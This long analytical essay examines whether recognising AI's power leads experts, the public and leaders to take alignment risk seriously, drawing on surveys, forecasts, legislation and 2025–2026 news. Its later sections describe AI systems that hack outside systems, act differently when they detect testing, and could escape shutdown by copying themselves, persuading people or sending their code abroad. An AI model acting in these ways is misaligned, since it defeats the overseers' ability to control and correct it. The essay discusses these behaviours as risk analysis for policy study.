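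This appears to conflict with what Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in 2025. She described public fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. But people can call a technology uncontrollable because they think no government will restrain the companies that sell it, and they may never have considered that a system could pursue aims its developers didn't choose.

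Although the Pew experts were calm about AI as a whole, they were at least as worried as the public about some faults they could observe for themselves, such as AI making things up. Seventy per cent of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions.

### Forecasts of harm

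Forecasters are harder to classify as optimists or pessimists, because they have to give numbers and dates for their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and members of the public. The Institute asked them when AI with broadly human-level abilities would arrive. It also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI will affect human society by 2040. Comparing the answers can show whether forecasters become more worried as AI improves.

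The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a further survey from May and June 2026, found that both experts and superforecasters thought a major AI-driven harm event was more likely than not by 2050. But criminals can hurt people with AI that isn't superhuman, so a forecaster can be quite worried about AI without having a particular opinion about alignment.

The Institute also asked many of its questions under different assumptions about how quickly AI advances. This is a good way to test whether people link power with risk, because each person judges both a slower and a faster future. If someone gives a higher estimate of the risk for the faster one, their job or temperament can't explain the difference. But a forecaster who thinks rapid progress would be dangerous may not be worried, because they may also think it very unlikely.

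It isn't clear whether superforecasters' or subject experts' forecasts deserve more weight. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts the two groups made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Accuracy over three years can show which forecasters follow the news carefully, but not which are right about a disaster that would happen only once.

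### AI literacy

Surveys of the public often measure "AI literacy", meaning how well people can understand, use and evaluate AI. Findings are mixed on whether higher AI literacy makes people more worried about AI. Brauner and colleagues cite Lee and others, who found in 2024 that people who knew more about ChatGPT saw more risk in AI. They also cite Crockett and others, who found in 2020 that computer science students trusted AI more than the public did and saw less risk in it.

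Two recent Dutch studies are inconclusive. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) surveyed 3,915 people about automated decisions in medicine. People who rated their own AI literacy higher saw neither more nor less risk. Those more familiar with various forms of AI saw slightly more risk, and those who consulted chatbots about their health saw slightly less. *LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,388 people about the risks of health chatbots and found no clear link between perceived risk and either AI literacy or experience with chatbots, though people with more education saw more risk.

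Both teams recruited from the same panel of Dutch households, so national differences can't explain why their results for chatbot use differ. The results might differ because Westerbeek and colleagues asked for a single rating of how risky it would be to automate more medical decisions, while Beets and colleagues asked about ten specific risks, such as a chatbot leaking private information. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may feel that medical AI is safe in general and still agree that it could leak her records.

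The measures of knowledge have problems too. Both teams asked people to rate their own AI literacy, so people who overestimate their knowledge get high scores. One of the five items on Westerbeek and colleagues' familiarity scale was deepfakes, which are faked videos and recordings often made to deceive people. Anyone familiar with deepfakes already knows about one hostile use of AI, so this item may account for part of the link between familiarity and perceived risk.

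People more familiar with AI saw both more benefit and more risk in it, and familiarity was more strongly linked to benefit. This would be expected if people who learn about AI learn about both its benefits and its risks, and it doesn't fit the inverse relation between benefit and risk. But the effects are small. A person one standard deviation more familiar with AI than average saw only about 0.07 standard deviations more risk.

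A little knowledge of AI may also be worse than none. The political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a computer or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

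Horowitz and Kahn's participants were ordinary adults, and the other surveys also provide little information about people in power. McClain and colleagues received too few replies from experts in government to report them separately. If officials resemble other adults, a minister who has had a few briefings on AI may have about the level of knowledge at which people trust it most.

### Researchers who know the alignment arguments

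None of these measures shows whether someone knows why an AI system might pursue the wrong goal. Field came closer to measuring this by asking AI experts how well they knew terms from the alignment literature, such as instrumental convergence and scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors). According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

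The experts who were least worried about catastrophe also knew least about AI safety concepts. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. The less experts knew about instrumental convergence, the more they tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23.

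Safety researchers stood out in their knowledge and their opinions. Field asked respondents to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
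| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The people who worried most also believed most strongly in the power of existing methods. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered. If two of the seven had each answered two points lower on the first statement, the group's average would have been 3.00 instead of 3.57.

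Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the survey. The programme probably attracts people who already think AI will be powerful and dangerous, and its fellows then spend months talking to each other. The gap between their answers and the academics' is probably too large to be due to chance, but it may not hold for safety researchers elsewhere.

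The seven safety researchers also affect the comparisons based on knowledge. About 20 respondents seem to have known scalable oversight well, so the 15% of them who thought we can always turn AIs off would be three people. None of the safety researchers can have agreed, because their average was only 1.29. If all seven knew the term well, removing them would leave three out of 13, or 23%. That is still below 41%, but 13 people are far too few to support a conclusion.

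The academics and industry engineers in Field's survey show that people can build AI systems without thinking their methods are very powerful. Their doubts about AGI could explain much of their calm, since people who think AI will never be very capable have little reason to fear losing control of it. If so, we would expect researchers to have become more worried as AI improved. The Anthropic staff, most of whom expect Nobel-level discoveries by 2030, clearly don't share those doubts.

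Anthropic's staff would be a poor test of whether belief in AI's power makes people worry. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity. If its employees are unusually worried about alignment, that may be because worried people applied for jobs there.

### The reading experiment

Field's reading experiment, which produced no clear rise in concern, used writing by Stuart Russell, text from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and an older warning about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy. For comparison, it also used a magazine article about the malicious use of AI that didn't mention AGI or human extinction.

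No text clearly affected these experts more than the others, though readers found Russell's the most convincing. Aschenbrenner's vivid account of what AI might soon do had no detectably larger effect than the magazine article.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. If individual changes of mind had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an average shift of less than about a third of a point would have been indistinguishable from chance. Many of these experts had probably also heard such arguments before.

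Some readers' comments show why a text about AI's power may not teach anyone about its risks. One reader complained that the text extrapolated naively from past trends, and so wasn't convinced that AI would be powerful. Another objected that the United States was restricting AI development while enemy nations were overtaking it. That reader believed that AI mattered, but the danger they had in mind was the country falling behind its enemies.

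### Three kinds of AI knowledge

The surveys disagree partly because "knowing about AI" can mean at least three things. People can know how to use it, how to build it, or why it might pursue aims that its developers didn't intend. An office worker who uses a chatbot for half her work has the first kind of knowledge, and an engineer who trains the chatbot has the second. A philosopher who has never written code could have the third.

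People who use AI learn what it can do for them, and some begin to worry about their jobs, but using AI has no consistent relation to how risky people think it is. People who build AI tend to be more optimistic than the public, though they worry about errors and bias as much as the public does. In these surveys, only knowledge of the alignment arguments is associated with concern about catastrophe, and the evidence for that association comes from one small sample.

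Experts in building AI don't necessarily know the alignment arguments. In Field's survey, 70% of the academics had either never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about technical machine learning than the others.

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical more because they don't know the alignment literature than because they have read it and disagree. If so, teaching them the arguments should make them more concerned. But readers could also be more worried than non-readers because worried researchers are more interested in the subject. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers are worried about AI, and that reading about alignment changes nobody's mind. If half of the worried researchers read about it, and 10% of the other 80 do, then 10 of the 18 readers are worried (56%), compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers (12%).

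Both explanations are probably true to some extent. The argument against mirror bacteria convinced Kate Adamala to give up her own project, so a good argument can persuade an expert who has reasons to resist it. Other people hear an argument and remain unconvinced. In Field's survey, 29% of those who knew instrumental convergence well still thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

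A university could test how much the arguments themselves contribute. If 400 machine-learning students applied for an alignment course with 200 places, the university could choose among them by lottery and survey all 400 before the course and a year after it. Since all of them would have been interested enough to apply, any difference between the two groups would have to come from the course. But the result would apply only to people who wanted to hear the arguments. To learn whether the course works on other people, the university would have to make it compulsory for a random half of its students.

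## What political and company leaders say about AI's power and its risks

Presidents and chief executives rarely answer surveys, but many discussed AI in their speeches, plans and bills in 2025 and 2026.

The table below sorts some leaders by whether they stress AI's power and whether they treat alignment risk as serious. Leaders count as stressing AI's power if they have said that it will match or surpass people, or change the world as much as industrialization did. Wanting one's own country to lead in AI doesn't count, because that concerns AI's strategic value. Leaders count as treating alignment risk as serious if they have said that AI systems could escape human control and have called for action to prevent it. The brackets show which kinds of risk each leader has named most clearly.

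| | Treats alignment risk as serious | Says little about it, or leaves it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Stresses AI's power | Dario Amodei, Anthropic (all three kinds); Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (all three); Sam Altman, OpenAI (accident); Senators Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (accident) | Donald Trump (hostile use, later accident); JD Vance (hostile use); Mark Zuckerberg, Meta (unspecified); Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission (none prominently) |
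| Stresses benefits or strategic value instead | Ding Xuexiang, Chinese vice-premier (racing), with some doubt | Keir Starmer, as British prime minister (none prominently) |

Each placement rests on a few statements, and several placements are debatable. Still, leaders who call AI an enormous force clearly differ in how much they say about losing control of it. The bottom left is nearly empty, perhaps because it is hard to warn about losing control of AI without also saying that it will be very capable.

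### The White House

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He had come to talk about opportunity, and he compared AI to the steam engine. He did warn that authoritarian governments would use AI for war and surveillance.

Vance didn't mention alignment risk in this speech, but he knew about it by that May, when he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems with the wrong aims take over. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

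In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. Most of the plan was about building faster than China. It also stated that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and recommended research on interpreting and controlling them, partly because the military can't rely on systems whose behaviour it can't predict. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to remove onerous regulations, and doesn't mention the poor understanding or the recommended research.

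In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. In June Trump signed an order that expanded federal oversight of advanced models, with a focus on cybersecurity. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked companies for a month's access to models before release, instead of the 90 days in an earlier draft. Mythos's abilities had made officials worry about AI's risks, but mainly about hostile use.

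The administration turned to accidents later, when six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. In some of these failures, OpenAI's own models hacked outside systems. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that Vance welcomed working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

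On the same day, Trump said that AI would eclipse the Industrial Revolution and ordered the government to call it "Super Intelligence," a change announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Few heads of government have stressed AI's power more. But he had been doing so for some time before the accord, so the failures are a better explanation for the timing of his action than his belief in AI's power.

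The administration may also take the risk more seriously than its speeches suggest. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that officials have not published the rules they discuss with the companies. In October Trump set up a four-member Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* presents the force as a way to lead the AI race, but by December it had told developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the year. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

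### China, Europe and Britain

At Davos in January 2025, Ding said that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes aren't under control. He also called reckless competition between countries a "grey rhino", meaning a large, visible danger that people ignore. He clearly warned about the risks of countries racing each other, but was less clear about what might go wrong with the AI systems themselves.

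Official Chinese statements are also hard to interpret because they use "controllable" in more than one sense. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". He also asked for "controllable" chips and software, meaning that foreigners can't cut off the supply. A reader who takes every "controllable" as a reference to alignment will overestimate how often Chinese leaders mention it. In its 2024 AI safety framework, the country's technical standards body more explicitly discusses systems that might gather resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people.

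At the European Commission, too, officials have been more explicit about alignment risk than their president, Ursula von der Leyen. In May 2025 she argued for a more flexible budget, saying that her staff had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Two months later the Commission published a code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI, which lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess.

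Starmer called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in January 2025, and his examples included finding potholes and helping teachers plan lessons. The next month his government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized crime and national security. The institute still studies how AI systems might escape control.

This change of emphasis went beyond Britain. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that international meetings on AI have shifted their focus from safety to sovereignty, investment and adoption. A prime minister at such a meeting will mostly hear about AI's strategic value, even if her government employs people who could explain alignment risk to her.

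### Members of Congress

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill to require a "kill switch". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators expected none of the proposals to advance. A kill switch is a response to accidents more than to enemies, but it would work only if people were able to use it, and the safety researchers in Field's survey doubted that they would be.

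Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill that would have the government test advanced models for scheming and loss of control before release. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes them pressing congressional leaders for a vote on it.

Other lawmakers have taken catastrophic risk seriously while leaving out a central part of alignment. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which Bullock considers the best federal framework proposed by that July, though he thinks it is harmful as written because it would override state laws. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws whose definitions of a "critical safety incident" include a model deceiving its developers to evade their controls. The draft's definition leaves out such deception, but it is broader in one respect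 because it doesn't require that anyone has been hurt.

In July Trahan and Obernolte turned one part of the draft into a bill requiring independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Trahan has since revised the bill as the FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte's formal support. Hashim and colleagues compare her version with two proposals from December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

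Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before staff use them. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and require human oversight when AI systems help to build their successors. These provisions address failures that could happen inside the laboratory without an enemy's involvement. Most of them would take 18 months to take effect.

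A bill's text is somewhat better evidence of understanding than a speech, because the drafters have to specify what they want to prevent. But staff and outside groups do much of the drafting. A politician also risks little by sponsoring a bill that probably won't pass, and so may not have thought hard about it.

### The company heads

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". His list of dangers began with AI systems pursuing their own aims and also included terrorists, tyrants and mass unemployment. His company's prospectus, which Basu quotes, warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

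Altman wrote in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He put solving alignment first among the tasks ahead. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Hassabis told the American programme *60 Minutes* in 2025 that his two main worries were people using AI for harm and AI systems becoming too autonomous to control. He added that competition might lead companies to cut corners on safety.

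Zuckerberg describes AI's power much as the others do but says less about what could go wrong. In a July 2025 letter he said superintelligence was "now in sight" and would raise "novel safety concerns", but he didn't say what they were. At the White House in September 2026 he spoke about layers of auditing and the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Alignment researchers want roughly that, a system that works as intended, but the public can become confident in a system that doesn't.

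Amodei, Altman and Hassabis were worried about alignment risk before they had powerful systems to run, so their concern doesn't show that running an AI company teaches people about it. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Zuckerberg came to AI from social media, but four people are too few to tell whether that background explains why his views differ from those of the other three.

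### Handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI company heads argued about whether people should voluntarily give up control to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. She cited Amodei's comment from February that people will want AI to take over "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and noted that he also expects many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions than AI would. Self-driving cars are the usual example, because requiring a human driver would lead to more deaths if the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

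Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman called the idea terrible. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society, which he distinguished from AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also wanted humans to supervise AI systems that build other AI systems. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

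Voluntarily handing control to AI is different from alignment risk, in which an AI system takes control that nobody meant to give it. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, objected that God gave dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents". That objection would apply even to a perfectly aligned machine. Someone could also be terrified of misaligned AI and still want to hand over many decisions once engineers had solved alignment. So a leader who promises to keep humans in control may not have thought about alignment at all.

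In a second article, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Mills quotes Amodei making a related complaint, accusing his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Amodei is a competitor, and his own shares had fallen below their offer price that day, but readers can check his complaint against what each company builds.

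### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, and Anthropic sued.

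Amodei argued that current AI isn't reliable enough for the weapons, which is a concern about accidents. He objected to surveillance because of the harm a government might do on purpose. Pentagon officials answered that the law already limits what the military may do and that a contractor shouldn't add its own limits. Both sides thought Claude was powerful enough to justify the dispute, but they disagreed about who should decide how to use it. Someone could support either side without having any opinion about alignment.

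In the same month, Amodei told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be "needed for the defense of democracy" if adversaries deployed them first. Bob Work, who was also well aware of accident risk, had taken almost the same position years earlier. In May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks.

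### Four levels of belief

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. His LessWrong post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) describes four levels that a policymaker passes through. At level 0, she knows that serious people think there is a big problem. At level 1, she is convinced that AI threatens humanity's existence. At level 2, she pushes for safety, and at level 3, she does so alone or to her own disadvantage.

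Segerie estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums haven't reached level 0. Congress is further along. He cites a count of 40 members, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, though in a later comment he gives 39 (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats). He puts only about three at level 3 and mentions Hawley, Blumenthal and Sanders.

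He adds that the number of such members has risen from "a handful" in early 2023, doubling roughly every 5.5 months. That rate could only describe part of the period, because growth from five members to 40 in about 40 months is three doublings, or one about every 13 months.

Segerie searched 1,534 written submissions to a UN consultation on AI, many of them from civil-society groups, and found that 518 contain the word "cyber" but only one contains "takeover". But a submission can describe a takeover without using the word. A commenter had an AI model read all the submissions and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine of those mentioned extinction or humanity losing power altogether.

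Segerie's think tank talks to policymakers, so he has an interest in concluding that someone should talk to more of them, and he tells readers to discount his views accordingly. He also bases his estimates of what officials believe on his own meetings with them, and an official may feign ignorance to end a meeting early.

The four levels don't measure belief in AI's power. A minister below level 0 might expect AI to transform civilization or might think it a fad. Segerie suspects the second, because the first thing he would like policymakers to know is that superintelligence is a real possibility. If he is right, most of them believe in neither AI's power nor its risks, so their lack of concern is little evidence about whether believing in the power would lead them to believe in the risks.

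Segerie's account of what happened after Mythos is more useful. News of the model helped him raise the subject of cyberattacks with ministers' advisers, "but people stopped there". Some asked whether it was just hype. The same news had led Trump's officials to write an order about cybersecurity. Segerie reports that ministers at the last G7 meeting included cyber, chemical and biological threats in their declaration but not loss of control.

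### Tabletop exercises

Researchers can use simulations to study how people respond to a loss of control over AI. In Robot Insurgency, an exercise the RAND Corporation described in 2025, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a wave of cyberattacks that might have come from AI systems acting on their own. Their preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. This makes sense, because threatening retaliation may deter a foreign government but won't stop a program that nobody commands.

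In Intelligence Rising, another game, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. In 2024, people who had run 43 sessions reported that races between the teams were destabilizing and that cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

These exercises can show whether players understand a danger once they face it, but not whether belief in AI's power would have led them to expect it, because the organizers supply both the powerful AI and the disaster. In a better test, the organizers would brief officials only on what a new system can do, then present an ambiguous incident, such as an unexplained power cut. Observers would record how long it took anyone to suggest that the government's own AI system had caused it. Comparing this group with a second one, told that the system was much weaker, would show whether knowing about its power made any difference.

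### Reasons to stress or hide power and risk

Leaders have reasons to say things about AI that they don't believe and to withhold things they do. A chief executive who calls AI the most powerful technology in history may be trying to raise money. Warning that it could end humanity makes her sound responsible and also implies that her product is extraordinarily capable. The warning also protects the company if it appears in a prospectus, because investors can sue over undisclosed risks. Yet Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of handing over decisions, because they fear it will increase the public backlash.

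Politicians face similar pressures. Promising an industrial revolution attracts investment, while talk of uncontrollable machines can make a minister look foolish or weak on China. Segerie cites Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, who found that people in global policy circles considered it impolite to mention very powerful AI because they saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Leaders in such circles might believe in AI's power without saying so.

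Even people who work on AI risks sometimes avoid mentioning them to officials. Segerie describes a joint submission by about ten groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI. They named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared officials would stop reading. His own think tank refused to sign the submission, but it had earlier removed the page about risks from its website.

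A minister's silence about alignment is weak evidence that they aren't worried about it. Suppose that 20% of ministers are seriously worried, and that 30% of those mention alignment in speeches. Suppose 10% of the others also mention it, because an adviser put it in. Out of 100 ministers, six worried and eight unworried ones will mention it, so a minister who does has a 43% chance of being worried, up from 20%. Of the 86 who don't mention it, 14 are worried, or 16%, which is only slightly below the original 20%.

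Actions that go against a leader's own interests are better evidence. Hawley introduced his bill while his own party's administration favored the opposite approach. Anthropic risked its business with the government over the two uses it refused. Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it might have been, because the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

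Internal records can also reveal what leaders didn't intend to say. In September 2026, while Altman was presenting new products, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone had told the executives about the danger, as James Black had told Exxon's managers. But a single document can mislead as easily as a speech. An old Anthropic slide that became public through a lawsuit described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The slide alone doesn't show whether Amodei or anyone else believed that.

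## The argument that seeing AI's strategic value leads to seeing alignment risk

What leaders say, or don't say, reveals little about what they understand, so some people reason from leaders' interests instead. They argue that presidents and chief executives want to stay alive and in charge, and so should come to fear a technology that could push them aside. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked whether elite decision makers would handle the creation of human-level AI well without the special efforts that writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were calling for.

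### The 2013 argument for hope

Muehlhauser set out an argument that elites would cope with human-level AI. Its premises are that if people can see human-level AI coming, elites will probably take safety measures; that people probably will see it coming; and that if elites take safety measures, all will be well. Muehlhauser credited the argument's basic structure to the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman, but said that he didn't accept it himself and that Shulman might not accept the details.

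Governments had already acted on asteroids and spent heavily on climate change. Politicians have a stronger selfish reason to be cautious about AI than about the climate, because they can expect to die before the worst of the warming but could be killed in an AI disaster. People would probably see AI coming, because new ideas usually need years of tinkering and performance in fields such as speech recognition had mostly improved smoothly. Once alarmed, leaders could find good experts by looking for simple signs such as Nobel prizes, and early AI systems might help make later ones safe.

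Muehlhauser gave three reasons for doubt. He said that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs at more than 10%, and expected the safety measures to be inadequate. He had also noticed that many people who believed AI was just around the corner hadn't taken safety very seriously, which counts directly against the idea that belief in AI's power brings concern about its risks. His follow-up, *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013), collected other people's opinions and gave his own answer as "probably not".

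The prediction that there would be visible signs has held up well. AI has improved in public for years, and by September 2026 its failures had alarmed the White House enough that it reached an accord with six companies. So the argument now depends mostly on what leaders conclude from these signs.

### Four premises

To get from AI's strategic value to a leader who handles alignment risk well, the argument needs four premises:

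1. Leaders who see AI's power will ask what could go wrong.
2. Asking will lead them to alignment risk.
3. They will judge that risk serious.
4. They will then be able and willing to act.

The first three are enough to support the claim that leaders will come to worry about alignment, but the hope that their worry will do any good also depends on the fourth.

The whole argument can be implausible even if each premise is quite plausible. If each premise has an 80% chance of holding for a leader, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that the first three all hold is 0.8³, or about 51%, and the chance that all four hold is about 41%. The leader might still start to worry for another reason, such as an adviser explaining the problem to her, but the argument was supposed to show that she wouldn't need a separate warning.

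### Who gets it first

A leader who learns that AI will be powerful may ask only who will get it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote this recommendation alongside Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They argue that such a race has three dangers: the other side might win, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI altogether. Anyone who remembers the Cold War will think of the first two, but the third has no precedent in earlier arms races.

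Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as science fiction until they have some experience of it. If so, the argument often fails at the outset because it assumes that policymakers take superintelligence seriously. A minister who sees AI's strategic value but pictures only better drones has little reason to ask whether AI could escape her control.

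The best reply is that owners need their technology to work. Paul Christiano, whom Muehlhauser quotes among the optimists, argued that people will meet each problem of controlling AI after solving slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes. He thought that while systems still misbehave, companies have about as much reason to fix them as to make them more capable. For example, a general can't use a drone that ignores orders, however capable it is. On this view, leaders don't need much foresight, because they will learn what to ask from small failures.

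This is how the Turkish helicopter pilots learned from accident reports, and it probably works for visible failures, but it works less well for a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being watched. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often detect when developers are testing them, and sometimes act differently when they do. They also worry that apparent success in aligning early systems will make governments complacent. The cryptographer Wei Dai, one of Muehlhauser's pessimists, expected something similar. He thought years of visible progress in controlling AI would be followed by a system capable enough to escape, and that people would then rush to slow down too late.

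Christiano's argument therefore gives good reason to expect leaders to ask why an unreliable system fails, but less reason to expect them to ask whether a reliable system can be trusted with more responsibility.

### An AI that could outwit its owner

Even a leader who asks what could go wrong will probably think first of enemies, since governments have long experience of them and employ thousands of people to guard against them. The G7 ministers may have followed this habit when they named cyberattacks and biological weapons in their declaration, but not loss of control.

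One can argue that alignment risk is hard to miss once somebody takes AI's strategic value seriously. A very capable AI would be valuable because it could out-plan, out-hack and out-persuade a rival, and it could use the same abilities against its owner. A president who believes his AI could defeat every general in Beijing has little reason to think it would be helpless against his own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares people trying to contain such a system to three-year-olds trying to contain an adult.

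This reply shows that the AI is able to turn on its owner, but a leader also needs a reason to think that it would. A minister's bodyguard is strong enough to kill her, but she doesn't fear him because she trusts the people who vetted him. She may well think of AI the same way, as something powerful that belongs to her side.

Alignment researchers have an answer, but it comes from studying how AI systems learn. Like the agent in the coin experiment, a system can behave well in training and still have the wrong goal. Almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, an idea called instrumental convergence. The system could therefore harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

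A leader can't work any of this out from the fact that AI would help her defeat a rival. Someone has to tell her, and many of the AI experts in Field's survey hadn't heard of the argument either. Optimists reply that the argument is no harder to follow than the case for man-made climate change, and that scientists will explain it to advisers, who will explain it to politicians. That seems plausible over 30 years, but it is less reassuring if there are only five.

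She may also think that she can always shut the system down. Rendall and colleagues call this a fallacy, because a superintelligent system would have reason to prevent a shutdown and could do so by copying itself to other computers, persuading people to leave it on, or breaking into critical systems and bargaining. They also cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it might send its code to a weak foreign government, with instructions and a promise of world domination.

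Gloor's example may be the most likely to impress a head of government, since it presents an unfamiliar danger as a familiar one, a weapon falling into foreign hands. But the escape might be harder than it sounds, because a very capable model would probably need many specialized chips. Only some governments have them, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track where the chips are.

### Informed people who disagree

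The third premise is that leaders who understand alignment risk will judge it serious. But some well-informed people think other matters deserve more attention. For example, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet. They objected to treating it as something like a separate species.

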